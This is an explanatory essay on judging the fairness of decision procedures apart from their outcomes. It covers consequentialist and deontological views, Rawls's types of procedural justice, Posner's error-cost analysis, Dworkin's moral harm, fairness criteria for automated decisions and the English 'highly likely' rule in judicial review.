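# Judging the fairness of a decision process apart from its outcomes: consequentialist and non-consequentialist grounds

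## What is the difference between judging a process and judging its results?

Procedural fairness is the fairness of a decision process, meaning the steps, rules, information and people or machines involved in reaching a decision. Philosophers and psychologists, who often call it "procedural justice", distinguish it from the fairness of the result. Either can exist without the other. For example, a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, and a manager can pick the best candidate by a method that no applicant would accept. Accounts of what makes a process fair are broadly of two kinds. Some appeal to the effects of the process, such as correct verdicts, and others appeal to reasons that hold whatever its effects, such as respect for the person concerned or that person's claim to take part.

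An imaginary case shows where consequentialist and non-consequentialist grounds for judging a process diverge. A woman posts a video on a social media platform, and a neighbour's home address is legible in it. The platform's rules sensibly forbid publishing private addresses, and it removes the video without giving her a chance to reply. The removal is correct because the video did break the rule, and nothing she could have said would have shown otherwise. Similarly, a bank might refuse a man a loan without hearing him, and be right that he could not have repaid it.

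The outcome of a case is the decision and what follows from it, however the decision was reached. Here the video is gone, the neighbour has some privacy back and the woman has lost an audience. The lack of a hearing for the woman is part of the process. Someone who looks only at the outcome has nothing to object to, so anyone who objects that the woman had a claim to answer first has to explain where that claim comes from.

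### Consequentialism and its rivals

Consequentialism is the view that an act, rule or procedure is right or wrong only because of the value of its consequences. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which in the classic form of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill treats pleasure as the only thing good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry lists other consequentialists who add knowledge, friendship, freedom or beauty to the things worth bringing about.

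Card and Smith (2020) state consequentialism formally in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*. Let A be the set of actions open to the decision-maker, c(a) all the consequences of action a, and v a function that gives the value of those consequences. Under act consequentialism, the right action is the a in A with the highest v(c(a)). When the consequences are uncertain, the decision-maker weights the value of each possible consequence by its probability given the action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Rule consequentialism applies the same test to policies, which are rules that fix what to do in every situation, and selects the policy with the best results overall.

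The two versions can lead to different verdicts about the bank. Hearing this man is a waste if judged by what actually follows, since it changes nothing. A policy of hearings may still be worthwhile. Suppose each hearing uses up 1 unit of value and one hearing in twenty averts a mistake that would lose 40 units. Hearings then gain 1 unit per applicant on average (40/20 − 1), although this man's hearing loses 1 unit.

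Non-consequentialism is any view on which what is right depends on more than the value of consequences. Deontology, which rests on duties and rights, is the best-known kind. In Card and Smith's notation, a deontological theory is a constraint on A, the set of available actions, that rules some out before anyone compares values. If the bank owes every applicant a hearing, it can't refuse an applicant unheard, but it can choose any remaining action, such as hearing him and then refusing. This model suits strict duties best. A non-consequentialist can also hold that the duty to hear people is weighty but gives way when enough is at stake.

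Adding hearings to the list of good things does not turn a consequentialist into a deontologist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) entry explains that, on the familiar deontological view, each person must obey a norm, not maximise the number of times people obey it. Suppose that by refusing one man unheard, the bank could get a rival to hear five applicants whom the rival would otherwise turn away. A consequentialist who values each hearing equally, and sees no other drawback, would approve. A deontologist of this kind would object because the bank owes this man a hearing, and five hearings elsewhere do not fulfil that duty.

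### Three contrasts that people run together

People arguing about fair procedure often confuse three distinctions. The first is between judging the process and judging its outcome. The second is between basing that judgement on the value of consequences alone and basing it on other grounds as well. The third is between a procedure's instrumental value, as a means to something else such as correct decisions, and its non-instrumental value, which it has apart from anything it is a means to.

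Crossing object with ground gives four combinations, and each of them describes a position that people can hold.

| | Consequentialist ground | Non-consequentialist ground |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the process | A trial valued for accuracy, because convicting the guilty and clearing the innocent makes lives go better | A trial valued as respect, because the defendant is entitled to answer the charge |
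| Judging the outcome | A distribution judged by welfare: how well off people are under it | A distribution judged by desert: whether people get what they have earned |

A consequentialist can care about process. A utilitarian, for example, can care a great deal about cross-examination and appeals because they prevent some wrongful convictions, which do terrible harm. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Consequentialism* (2020), consequentialists may evaluate acts, rules or social institutions, and in each case "the value of outcomes will provide the justification". People can also object to outcomes on non-consequentialist grounds. Someone who complains that an idler earned more than a hard worker is objecting to an outcome, but need not believe that swapping their pay would raise total welfare.

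This confusion appears in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022), a paper on AI regulation. The paper calls research consequentialist when it optimises a mathematical objective and neglects the decision process, and it classes work on procedural fairness as non-consequentialist or deontological. That work includes a framework by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues for designing systems around people's moral judgements about which facts a system may use. Yet a designer might leave out a fact because using it does harm, which is a consequentialist reason for changing a process. The paper also calls demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, a consequentialist definition of fairness because it concerns outcomes, but allows that the motive may be a deontological principle of equality. If so, the demand concerns outcomes but has non-consequentialist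 grounds, and it belongs in the lower right-hand cell.

Desert does not belong in that cell as clearly as the table suggests. Some consequentialists count desert, or fairness itself, among the things good in themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism points out. Those who value desert in this way would try to bring about as much deserved reward as possible. Desert is a non-consequentialist ground when it gives someone a claim, such as a worker's claim to the pay she earned, that holds even if ignoring it would produce more deserved pay elsewhere.

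The distinction can also blur, because a judgment about results can depend entirely on the process that produced them. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if everyone acquired their holdings legitimately, through voluntary contract or gift from someone entitled to them, going back to a just first acquisition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry classes this theory as purely procedural because the shape of the final distribution is irrelevant to it.

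A person can value a process instrumentally on non-consequentialist grounds, though instrumental value and consequentialism often go together. Someone may think that an innocent person has a right against punishment that no gain in public safety could outweigh, and value trials because they protect that right. This person values the trial as a means, but the reason is not consequentialist. A consequentialist, in turn, may hold that a hearing is good in itself, apart from any mistake it prevents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry allows for this by counting among an action's "overall consequences" everything it brings about, including the action itself. Consequences in this sense include more than the outcome. A consequentialist may therefore weigh the fact that the platform removed the video without a hearing, even though that fact is not part of the outcome.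 Whether this does justice to the woman's complaint is disputed.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on metrics for AI impact assessments, argues that if a procedure matters only for the kind of outcome it leads to, assessors need to measure only outcomes, and a separate notion of procedural justice is superfluous. The paper keeps procedural justice separate from the justice of outcomes because whether procedures matter only in this way remains an open philosophical question. The argument is sound about what ultimately matters, but measuring only outcomes is often impractical because assessors cannot observe whether an outcome was right. Courts, for example, have no independent record of who is guilty against which to check their verdicts, so even someone who cares only about verdicts has to look at how a court handles evidence.

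### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

How far we can judge a procedure by its results depends on whether a right result exists before the procedure begins. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sorts procedures into three kinds on this basis.

Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result, set before the procedure begins, and a procedure sure to reach that result. In Rawls's example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. Since the others will choose the larger slices first, the cutter does best by making all the slices the same size. (Rawls assumes that the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible.) Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at stake.

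In imperfect procedural justice, there is still an independent standard for the correct result, but no workable procedure is guaranteed to reach it. A criminal trial should end in conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Whether the defendant did so does not depend on the trial, and no workable set of rules will always establish it. A court may do everything properly and still convict an innocent person. Rawls attributes this injustice to an unlucky combination of circumstances rather than to human fault.

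Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the result. If the procedure is fair and people follow it properly, the result is fair, whatever it is. Rawls illustrates this with gambling, where bets are fair when nobody can expect to gain on average, everyone plays voluntarily and no one cheats. If two players start with 50 coins each and make only fair bets, they may end up with 100 and 0, or 50 and 50, and neither split is fairer than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice gives the similar example of a coin toss before a match, where neither team has a claim to bat first.

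In Rawls's account of pure procedural justice, an outcome is fair only if people actually carry out the procedure. A series of fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money, so if being a possible result were enough, almost any distribution would be fair. If one player steals another's 50 coins, the result isn't fair just because the dice could have produced it.

How we classify a procedure also depends on our theory of justice. A utilitarian has, at least in principle, an independent standard for judging every distribution, which is whether it yields the greatest net balance of satisfaction. For a utilitarian, the main institutions of a society are therefore a case of imperfect procedural justice, since they produce satisfaction more or less reliably. Rawls wants to treat the shares that people receive as a matter of pure procedural justice, provided that the background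 institutions are just.

The removed video and the refused loan are imperfect cases. Whether the video shows a private address, and whether the man could repay, are facts independent of the procedure, and no moderation system or credit check gets such facts right every time. We can therefore call the decisions correct even though the people affected were not heard. No one could say that a lottery had reached the correct winner without a draw. The platform's most natural defence, that a hearing would have changed nothing, also depends on an independent standard, so Rawls's condition blocks it in pure cases. Real moderation is often harder to classify. When people disagree about whether a joke is hateful, they may be disagreeing about how to apply an existing standard, or there may be no standard beyond what a fair procedure would settle.

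Calling a procedure imperfect does not settle whether accuracy is its only value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think the justice of a procedure depends largely on the outcomes it tends to produce, but the entry warns against assuming that a trial has no other value. Two procedures could produce the same results, yet one might be objectionable because it denies people an adequate opportunity to advance their claims or forces them to reveal things they find humiliating.

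*Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) applies Rawls's categories in mathematics. It treats fairness as a property of procedures that allocate outcomes, sets aside pure procedural justice, and proves that an imperfect procedure can be fair to every logically possible group only if it involves chance. Informally, if a procedure with fixed rules makes some mistakes, the people it gets wrong are themselves a group, and the procedure fails every one of them. Chance can spread the risk of error. How troubling the theorem is depends on whether one cares about every logically possible group, since most are collections of people with nothing socially important in common.

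### Accurate, fair, favourable or agreeable

"Good result" can mean at least four things. Accuracy is how well a decision matches an independent standard, where one exists. Distributive fairness is the fairness of who ends up with what, judged by a criterion such as equality, desert or need. Outcome favourability is whether the decision benefits the person judging it. Outcome alignment is whether an observer agrees with the decision. The last term comes from *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022), a survey experiment with US Facebook users.

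The removal of the video is accurate but unfavourable to the woman who posted it. Once she notices the address, she may agree that the video had to go, but the outcome is still unfavourable to her. Her neighbour finds the removal favourable. A stranger who regards all such rules as censorship disagrees with it, though it neither helps nor harms them. Judging distributive fairness requires comparing the woman's case with others. If the platform removes her video and leaves up a celebrity's video with the same fault, the decision about her is still accurate, but the rule burdens her and not the celebrity. The process is probably at fault too, since someone has applied the rule inconsistently.

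The most important of these distinctions is between what is favourable and what is fair. Rawls argues that closing certain offices to some groups might benefit everyone, including the people excluded, if it drew better work from those allowed in. The excluded would still be right to feel unjustly treated, partly because they would lose the chance to develop and exercise their abilities in the role. In *Organizational Justice*, Colquitt reviews some four decades of psychological research and reports that people ask "Was that fair?" as well as "Was that good?", and that hundreds of studies have found perceptions of fairness to be distinct from favourability and satisfaction.

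Judging a process is distinct from judging its results, but the two are not independent. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that the effect of a fair procedure on people's reactions depends on how favourable the outcome is, and that the effect of the outcome depends on how fair the procedure is. An experiment on hearings that looks only at people who lost may therefore be a poor guide to how people who won would react.

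### What is fair and what people perceive as fair

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a process or decision to be, as researchers measure it through surveys, interviews or choices. These judgements can be mistaken. Pan and colleagues draw a similar distinction for legitimacy. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that authority must meet to be justified, while in the descriptive sense it is people's acceptance of authority. Their experiment measures legitimacy in the descriptive sense.

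Computer scientists also use "fairness" for formal criteria, which are mathematical properties of a system's outputs, such as demographic parity. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) contrast these criteria with perceived fairness. A system can satisfy its formal criteria and still seem unjust to the people it affects. They hypothesize that this happens partly because people judge a system mainly against their own picture of how it works, which is often incomplete or wrong. If the woman believed that the platform removed her video because of her politics, she would rate the process as unfair even if it took no account of her politics. A courteous message could lead her to rate it as fairer without changing how the platform decided. Satisfying a formal criterion does not prove a system fair either, because the choice of criterion needs a moral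 argument.

Lindermayr and colleagues propose that an algorithmic system is fair only if it passes formal checks and the people subject to its decisions judge it fair. Their framework is at an early theoretical stage and untested. The second condition makes perception part of fairness itself, which is a much stronger claim than that perception matters for trust and acceptance. But people who are used to being ignored may stop expecting a hearing, and under this proposal their resignation would make it easier for the system to count as fair.

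The same distinction applies to explanations of why people want a hearing. Psychologists use the word "voice" for the chance to state one's case to whoever decides. The error-correction account is the hypothesis that people value appeals, hearings and human review only because these catch mistakes. This is a claim about people's reasons that evidence can support or undermine. If it is true, we would expect the woman to stop minding the missing hearing once she accepts that the removal was correct. But her no longer minding would not settle whether the platform owed her a hearing.

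## How can a procedure be judged by the decisions it produces?

The instrumental case for good procedure is that careless methods produce wrong decisions, and wrong decisions hurt people. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being entitled to a hearing. Jeremy Bentham gave it its classic form in the early nineteenth century. He separated substantive law, which sets out people's rights and duties, from "adjective" law, which sets out how courts apply it. For Bentham, adjective law exists mainly to secure correct decisions, meaning decisions that apply the substantive law to the true facts. Its second aim is to limit the delay, expense and vexation of reaching them. On this view, a rule that allows cross-examination is good if it prevents enough mistakes to be worth the trouble it causes.

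Courts do other good, such as giving citizens a part in public life and bringing dangerous products to light through lawsuits. In *Justifying Procedural Reform*, a draft book on American civil procedure, Bone treats these benefits as welcome side effects. If courts got liability wrong 70 per cent of the time, flipping a coin would be more accurate, and Bone thinks no sensible person would keep such courts for their other benefits.

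### Adding up the cost of mistakes

Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, turned the instrumental case into a sum. Error costs are the harm that follows when courts fail to do what the law intends. Direct costs are the time and money that judges, lawyers, litigants and witnesses spend. The best procedure has the lowest total:

total cost = (probability of an error × cost of an error) + direct cost

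Spending another dollar on procedure is worthwhile only if it cuts error costs by at least a dollar.

Much of the harm comes from what people do when they expect courts to make mistakes. Suppose a company could prevent an accident that would cost its victim 100 by buying a safety device for 90. If courts always make the company pay for its accidents, it buys the device. If courts mistakenly let it off one time in five, it expects to pay only 80, so it doesn't buy the device and the accident happens. Posner adds that potential victims, who can no longer count on full compensation, have more reason to protect themselves, which offsets part of the loss.

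Posner applied the formula to whether government agencies should hold trial-type hearings when they deport people, revoke licences or withdraw security clearances. He complained that lawyers answered this question from "a purely visceral sense of fairness" or from a formal distinction between penalties and other sanctions. The economic approach compares the cost of a hearing, which Posner expected to be low in many cases, with how much likelier a mistake is without one and how much damage it would do. The added risk of a mistake depends on whether the dispute is about facts that a trial-type hearing establishes best. The formula can therefore justify generous procedures to prevent errors such as mistaken deportation. Posner admitted that the estimates would be crude. They also require a monetary value for the harm of being deported by mistake, which the formula doesn't supply.

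Bone counts two kinds of error separately because a reform that reduces one often increases the other. If courts demand more factual detail before a lawsuit can start, they turn away more baseless claims, but also some sound ones brought by people who can't get the evidence until the lawsuit is under way.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and is deciding whether to have a person review every removal. Each review costs 2 units. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrongful removals, and each correction is worth 50 units.

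| Wrongful removals | Caught by review | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4,000 | 2,000 | +2,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2,000 | −1,600 |

Review is worth twice what it costs when the platform makes 100 mistakes, breaks even at 50 (one removal in twenty), and costs five times what it is worth at 10. On this account, the case for review disappears as the platform's first decisions become more accurate, even though each of the ten people still wronged is as badly off as before.

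Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly restore one in every hundred correctly removed posts, and each such mistake also costs 50, review can do more harm than good even if it is free. With only 10 wrongful removals, for example, reviewers would restore about 10 posts that should have stayed down and 8 that should not have been removed.

With 10 wrongful removals, reviewing everything is still worthwhile if correcting a mistake is worth more than 250 units, as it might be when someone's livelihood depends on the post. The platform could also review only on request. If 50 people appeal, including all ten whose posts it wrongly removed, review uses 100 units and still produces a net gain of 400. As a system becomes more accurate, the case for reviewing everything therefore weakens much sooner than the case for appeals.

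### Can fairness leave everyone worse off?

Someone might want to keep universal review despite the loss of 1,600 units because they think people have a claim to it. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* that policy makers should give such a claim no weight of its own and should judge legal rules only by how they affect people's well-being. They do not object to concern about the distribution of income, which an assessment based on well-being can already include. Their position is extreme even among economists of law. Coleman (2003) observes in *The Grounds of Welfare*, a critical review, that most scholars in the field want efficiency to be one factor among several.

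The best-known argument for their position had appeared two years earlier, in Kaplow and Shavell's *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999). It runs as follows:

1. If everyone is better off under one rule than under another, the first rule is better. This is the weak Pareto principle.
2. A notion of fairness gives weight to something other than well-being, so it must sometimes favour a different rule from the one that well-being favours.
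3. Some situations are symmetric. Everyone has the same income and preferences and runs the same risks, so whichever rule gives one person the best prospects gives everyone the best prospects.
4. When a notion of fairness favours a different rule in a symmetric situation, it therefore favours one that makes everyone worse off.
5. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must, to be consistent, give notions of fairness no weight.

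The second premise must hold in symmetric situations in particular, and Kaplow and Shavell show how to construct one where it does. Every driver is as likely to cause an accident as to suffer one. Under a negligence rule, which makes drivers pay only when they are at fault, each person's well-being is 100. Under strict liability, which makes them pay regardless of fault, it is 90. An analyst who thinks the negligence rule is fairer gives it a bonus of 5. Suppose the negligence rule becomes more expensive to run, and well-being under it falls to 88. Everyone would be better off by 2 under strict liability, but the analyst still prefers negligence, by 93 to 90. A smaller bonus produces the same conflict at a different level of costs. With a bonus of 1, for example, it arises when well-being under negligence is 89.5.

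They make the same argument about a right to take valid claims to court. When people are equally likely to sue and to be sued, litigation can cost them all more than they gain from deterrence and compensation. Reviewing removed posts can also cost users more than they gain. Suppose 1,000 users each have one removed post, ten of the removals are mistakes, and each post is equally likely to be one of them. If the users split the cost of review equally, each pays 2 units for an expected benefit of 0.4. Someone who values the fairness of review at 3 extra units per user would keep it, although every user expects to lose 1.6.

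A defender of review can object to the word "expects". Review makes everyone worse off only in prospect, since eight users would get their posts back, and for them it is well worth 2 units. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the argument also works where each person is certain to be an injurer once and a victim once, so that what people expect is also what they get. This keeps the argument valid but makes it less forceful, because people's luck usually doesn't even out as it does in that case, which is largely why a right to review matters.

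The legal scholars Howard Chang and Richard Craswell proposed a hybrid rule that follows fairness unless that would make everyone worse off, in which case it follows well-being. Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in a later paper also called *Fairness Versus Welfare*, answer that this rule can produce circular rankings. Suppose arrangement A is perfectly fair, B is somewhat unfair and C is very unfair. Everyone is better off in C than in A, but B makes some people better off and others worse off than either A or C does. The rule then ranks A above B and B above C because they are fairer, but ranks C above A because everyone is better off in C. Kaplow and Shavell also object that a difference of one penny to one person could determine whether the rule follows fairness or well-being.

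The circle is a fault in a rule that compares options two at a time. A defender of the hybrid could instead strike out every option that leaves everyone worse off than some other available option, and then choose the fairest of the rest. That removes A and selects B. A would have won if C had not been available, which is strange but not contradictory.

One can also reject the first premise. Kaplow and Shavell concede that reason alone doesn't forbid legal rules that hurt everyone. They hope the prospect will trouble people who favour fairness, since it is hard to say whom a rule is fair to if everyone loses by it. They also accept that real policies hardly ever make everyone worse off, but maintain that a principle which fails in simple cases can't be trusted in complicated ones. Someone who thinks people have a claim to be heard may reply that a claim is worth having precisely because it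 doesn't give way whenever others, or even its holder, would do better without it. The argument proves that the two principles conflict, but not which should take priority.

### Trust, distress and general rules

Kaplow and Shavell use "well-being" to cover whatever people care about. If harsh or careless treatment upsets people, that counts as much as it matters to them. A consequentialist can therefore include much more than Posner's two kinds of cost, whether or not fairness itself can be included.

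Compliance is one example. In *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?*, on the Blog of the APA, Morin-Martel cites research in which defendants who thought a procedure was unfair were more likely to see the legal system as illegitimate, which makes them less likely to obey the law later. On a platform, users who think nobody checks removals might post less, leave or evade the rules. In the example with ten mistakes, review falls short by 1,600 units over 1,000 removals. If knowing that a person has looked at the decision gives each user more than 1.6 units of benefit, in distress avoided and trust preserved, universal review is again worth having.

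But this benefit depends on what users believe. A sham review that upheld every removal, at a tenth of the price, would reassure them just as well until they found out. On the wider account, the sham is objectionable because it leaves mistakes in place and does damage if users discover it. Those objections are weak if mistakes are rare and discovery is unlikely. Distress can also count against an appeal procedure, since a slow appeal may prolong the worry it was meant to relieve.

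A consequentialist who judges rules, as in the bank example, can favour a hearing even where it changes nothing. Critics of instrumentalism point to cases where the result is already right and a hearing still seems due. Morin-Martel describes two replies. Officials may be unable to tell in advance which cases can safely do without a hearing, and our intuitions about the rare obvious case may come from ordinary cases, where hearings do prevent mistakes. According to Card and Smith, philosophers have also defended following rules on the grounds that people are bad at working out the best act each time and that rules help them coordinate.

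Suppose moderators skip review whenever they feel certain, and they are wrong in 6 per cent of those cases. Reviewing 1,000 of them would catch 48 of the 60 mistakes, a gain of 2,400 for a cost of 2,000. The rule "review even when you are certain" therefore produces better results than letting moderators decide when to skip review. This defence of the rule holds only while nobody can reliably tell which cases don't need it. If only one in a thousand removals of obvious spam is wrong, a better rule would exempt obvious spam, and rule consequentialists would have no reason to object.

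### Dworkin on the risk of injustice

Posner's formula leaves open how to measure the harm of a wrongful decision. A utilitarian would measure it by how much worse the decision makes people's lives, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that this misses part of the harm. "Principle, Policy, Procedure", a chapter of *A Matter of Principle* (Dworkin, 1985), starts from a puzzle about criminal trials. Innocent people have a right not to be convicted, and no saving of public money would justify prosecuting someone known to be innocent. Suppose that juries of twenty-five would be slightly more accurate than juries of twelve, but much more expensive. If we keep juries of twelve to save money, knowing that more innocent people will go to prison, do we violate their rights?

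Dworkin imagines a "cost-efficient society" that forbids officials to frame the innocent under any circumstances but chooses its trial procedures by weighing the suffering of people convicted by mistake against the benefits of cheaper trials. These policies are logically consistent, since framing someone involves a lie and an honest mistake does not. Dworkin still finds them morally inconsistent, and his argument distinguishes bare harm from moral harm. Bare harm is the pain, frustration and loss that punishment causes, whether or not it is just. Moral harm is the further injury of being punished unjustly, which a person suffers even if nobody ever discovers the mistake. When a community executes a sick old man for a treason he didn't commit, the bare harm may be small and the moral harm very great. The absolute ban on framing people makes sense only if moral harm is real and serious. But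 an accidental conviction also causes moral harm, which the society's cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

A utilitarian can reply that the ban is simply a useful rule because officials who felt free to consider framing people would do more damage in the long run. Dworkin answers that nobody has evidence for this and that utilitarians infer it from the intuition they are trying to explain. In any case, the imaginary society holds that framing the innocent would be wrong even if it were useful in the long run.

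It doesn't follow that accused people have a right to the most accurate trial possible. A society that put avoiding moral harm before everything else could never spend money on roads while its courts could still be improved. In their own lives, people accept some risk of injustice for quite modest gains when they make contracts and trust friends.

Dworkin therefore needs to explain why a known risk of convicting innocent people is more acceptable than framing one of them. He proposes two principles of fair play. First, political decisions must treat citizens as equals, so no decision may deliberately impose a much greater risk of moral harm on one person than on others, which rules out framing someone. Second, applying a rule that was fair when the community adopted it is not a new decision that must pass the same test, just as two people who reasonably agreed to toss a coin must accept how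 it lands. A rule of evidence can pass the test because, when the community adopts it, each citizen is about equally likely to face a mistaken charge and to share in the savings.

It follows that people have two rights. The first is a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, and a community would violate it by settling criminal cases with coin tosses. The second is a right to procedures that weigh moral harm consistently, in line with the value that the community's law as a whole places on avoiding it. Cutting juries from twelve to six in serious cases would violate the second right, because it would greatly reduce a protection that has long been central to criminal trials. Dworkin lets majority votes settle much of the question of what weight is proper, since reasonable people disagree about how bad moral harm is. This becomes unfair if some group is much more likely than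 the majority to be accused.

This view is instrumental, because it values trial procedures as protection against unjust results. It is non-consequentialist because rights limit the calculation. Recognising moral harm would not be enough, since a consequentialist could also accept that wrongful convictions are bad in themselves and enter a larger number for them in Posner's formula. Suppose two procedures each try 1,000 innocent people from the north of a country and 1,000 from the south. One convicts 10 from each region, and the other convicts 1 northerner and 17 southerners. The second procedure produces fewer wrongful convictions, 18 against 20, so anyone who only minimises moral harm should choose it. Dworkin's first principle counts against it because of the risk it imposes on southerners. A consequentialist could count unequal risk as another bad consequence, but would then have to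 weigh it against every other good. For Dworkin, the right to a minimum of protection overrides ordinary gains in general welfare.

Bone extends this reasoning to civil courts with an example about racial discrimination. Of 100 lawsuits accusing officials of discrimination, 10 are sound and 90 are baseless. Giving plaintiffs more power to demand documents and testimony would cut the failure rate of sound suits from 50 to 20 per cent, preventing 3 wrong results. It would also help people with baseless suits to extract settlements, raising their success rate from 20 to 40 per cent and adding 18 wrong results. A utilitarian would refuse the extra powers unless failing a victim of discrimination did more than six times the harm of an undeserved settlement. Bone replies that where a moral right is at stake, what matters is each real victim's 50 per cent chance of losing, not the number of sound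 suits. Costs still count, but courts can save money by simplifying other kinds of case, where less is at stake.

On Dworkin's view, wrongly removing a post is worse than the loss of an audience, provided that users have a right to keep up posts that break no rule. Such a right is easier to defend for a journalist's report than for a holiday photograph. His concern with how mistakes are distributed would matter even at low error rates. If most of the ten mistakes fell on speakers of one dialect that the platform's software misreads, the platform could not justify this to them by pointing out that mistakes are few. It also could not appeal to a majority decision unless its users had some say in its rules.

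### Consequences of automated decisions

Card and Smith argue for judging automated decisions by their consequences, and direct their argument mainly at the fairness criteria that computer scientists use. Some of these criteria restrict how a system may decide, regardless of the results. For example, a lender might forbid its software to use an applicant's age, or require it to treat similar applicants alike. Card and Smith consider such rules somewhat deontological because they don't account for the effects of adopting them.

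Other criteria do refer to results. Equal opportunity, for example, requires a lender to approve, among applicants who would repay, the same proportion of each group. Card and Smith object that such criteria cover only the people the system decides about and only the immediate decision, and make one statistical pattern all that matters morally. A loan can pay for an education or start a business that helps a whole neighbourhood, but easy credit can also ruin borrowers, as it did in the subprime mortgage crisis. A lender could satisfy equal opportunity in either case. Card and Smith want designers to consider effects on communities and on the distant future, the effect of replacing many human decision-makers with a single policy, and the option of not automating the decision at all.

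This view is hard to apply because it is so broad. Card and Smith concede that nobody has a universally acceptable way of valuing outcomes, and they call choosing one a political act. They present consequentialism as one perspective among several that designers should consult. Later work has tried to make consequentialism usable. *Learning to be Fair* (2021), written with help from a public defender's office in California, cites Card and Smith and develops a consequentialist approach to equitable decisions.

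The value of 50 units in the worked example is a political choice of this kind, and the number of mistakes can also be hard to determine. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could learn by approving some of them at random, but this would harm people who can't afford their loans, and Card and Smith are sceptical of using such methods on complex social problems. A platform can check its decisions more safely, because reviewing a removed post doesn't harm its author. If it stopped all review because only ten removals in 1,000 were wrong, it might not notice when the figure rose to 100. Reviewing a random 100 removals would cost 200 units and give it a rough estimate of its error rate.

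## What is wrong with an unfair process that reaches the right result?

Sometimes a public body treats a person unfairly but reaches the decision that a fair process would have reached anyway. Under English law, the person can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the public body acted lawfully and can cancel, or "quash", the decision if it didn't. But section 31(2A) of the *Senior Courts Act 1981* requires the court to refuse any remedy if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for that person "would not have been substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The unlawful decision then stands, unless the court makes an exception for reasons of "exceptional public interest".

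### How courts apply the rule

Parliament added the rule in 2015. Judges could already refuse a remedy if the outcome would inevitably have been the same. *Making a difference?* (Green and Rowlands, 2026), a guide to the case law by two barristers, explains that judges must now refuse one if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would have been the same or nearly the same. The government said it made the change because people were using judicial review to delay reasonable decisions. *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* (Crummey, 2020) reports that 132 of the 170 respondents to the official consultation opposed the change and 17 supported it. The senior judges who responded were among the opponents.

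The rule looks sensible in some cases. In Wales, a national park's planning committee approved two developments at a farm before it had the environmental assessments that the law required. Officials completed the assessments later that day and concluded that the developments would not harm a protected river under conditions practically identical to those the committee had already imposed. In *Bradbury and BBNPA* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused a remedy, although it held that the committee had broken the law. Objectors could have made all their points without seeing the assessments.

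The same judgment warned courts not to imagine the decision afresh and predict what the authority would have done, because that would draw them into judging whether the decision was a good one, which isn't their job in judicial review. They should look at how the error affected the decision the authority actually made. If they can't tell what the authority would otherwise have decided, the rule is unlikely to apply.

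Later in 2025, the Court of Appeal overturned a refusal of relief to a Ms Hippolyte. Jackson's *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* identifies this as the first such reversal. Hippolyte had applied to settle in the UK under the Windrush scheme for Commonwealth migrants and their families. The Home Secretary refused her application because Hippolyte had not been living in the UK between 2013 and 2020, and did not consider waiving the residence requirement. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026), the first judge thought the Home Secretary would very probably have refused anyway. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should not have weighed up a discretion that the Home Secretary had never exercised.

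The rule was still in force in July 2026, when the Court of Appeal considered it again. Bromley council in London had decided to close an adult education centre without consulting the 99 people with learning difficulties and disabilities who regularly used it. In January, a High Court judge had found that they were entitled to be consulted, but that consulting them would not have changed the outcome. Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026) reports that the appeal judges disagreed with the High Court judge about the outcome and quashed the closure decision. According to Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026), they thought it possible, perhaps probable, but not highly likely that the council would decide the same way again. The council had already changed its plans for the site, and the centre's users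 might have persuaded it to keep some classes there alongside new housing.

The court declined to rule out applying the rule to a failure to consult. The users won because their views might have changed the decision. If the judges had been sure that those views would not have changed it, the users would probably have had a right to be consulted but no remedy for its breach.

### The argument for the rule

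Crummey opposes the rule but tries to give it the best possible defence. The argument has five premises:

1. The government has a legitimate interest in reducing frivolous claims for judicial review.
2. The rule reduces them.
3. Restricting judicial review in this way is justifiable if it doesn't undermine the reason for having fair procedures.
4. Fair procedures are worth having only because they produce right outcomes.
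5. Refusing a remedy when a procedural flaw didn't affect the outcome doesn't undermine the value of fair procedures, as long as the outcome was correct.

Crummey doubts the second premise, partly because so many respondents opposed the change. But their replies are evidence of opinion, not of how many frivolous claims the rule prevents. A better reason for doubt is that proving an error made no difference takes time and evidence. Green and Rowlands, for example, advise public bodies that want to rely on the rule to explain their decision-making fully in a witness statement.

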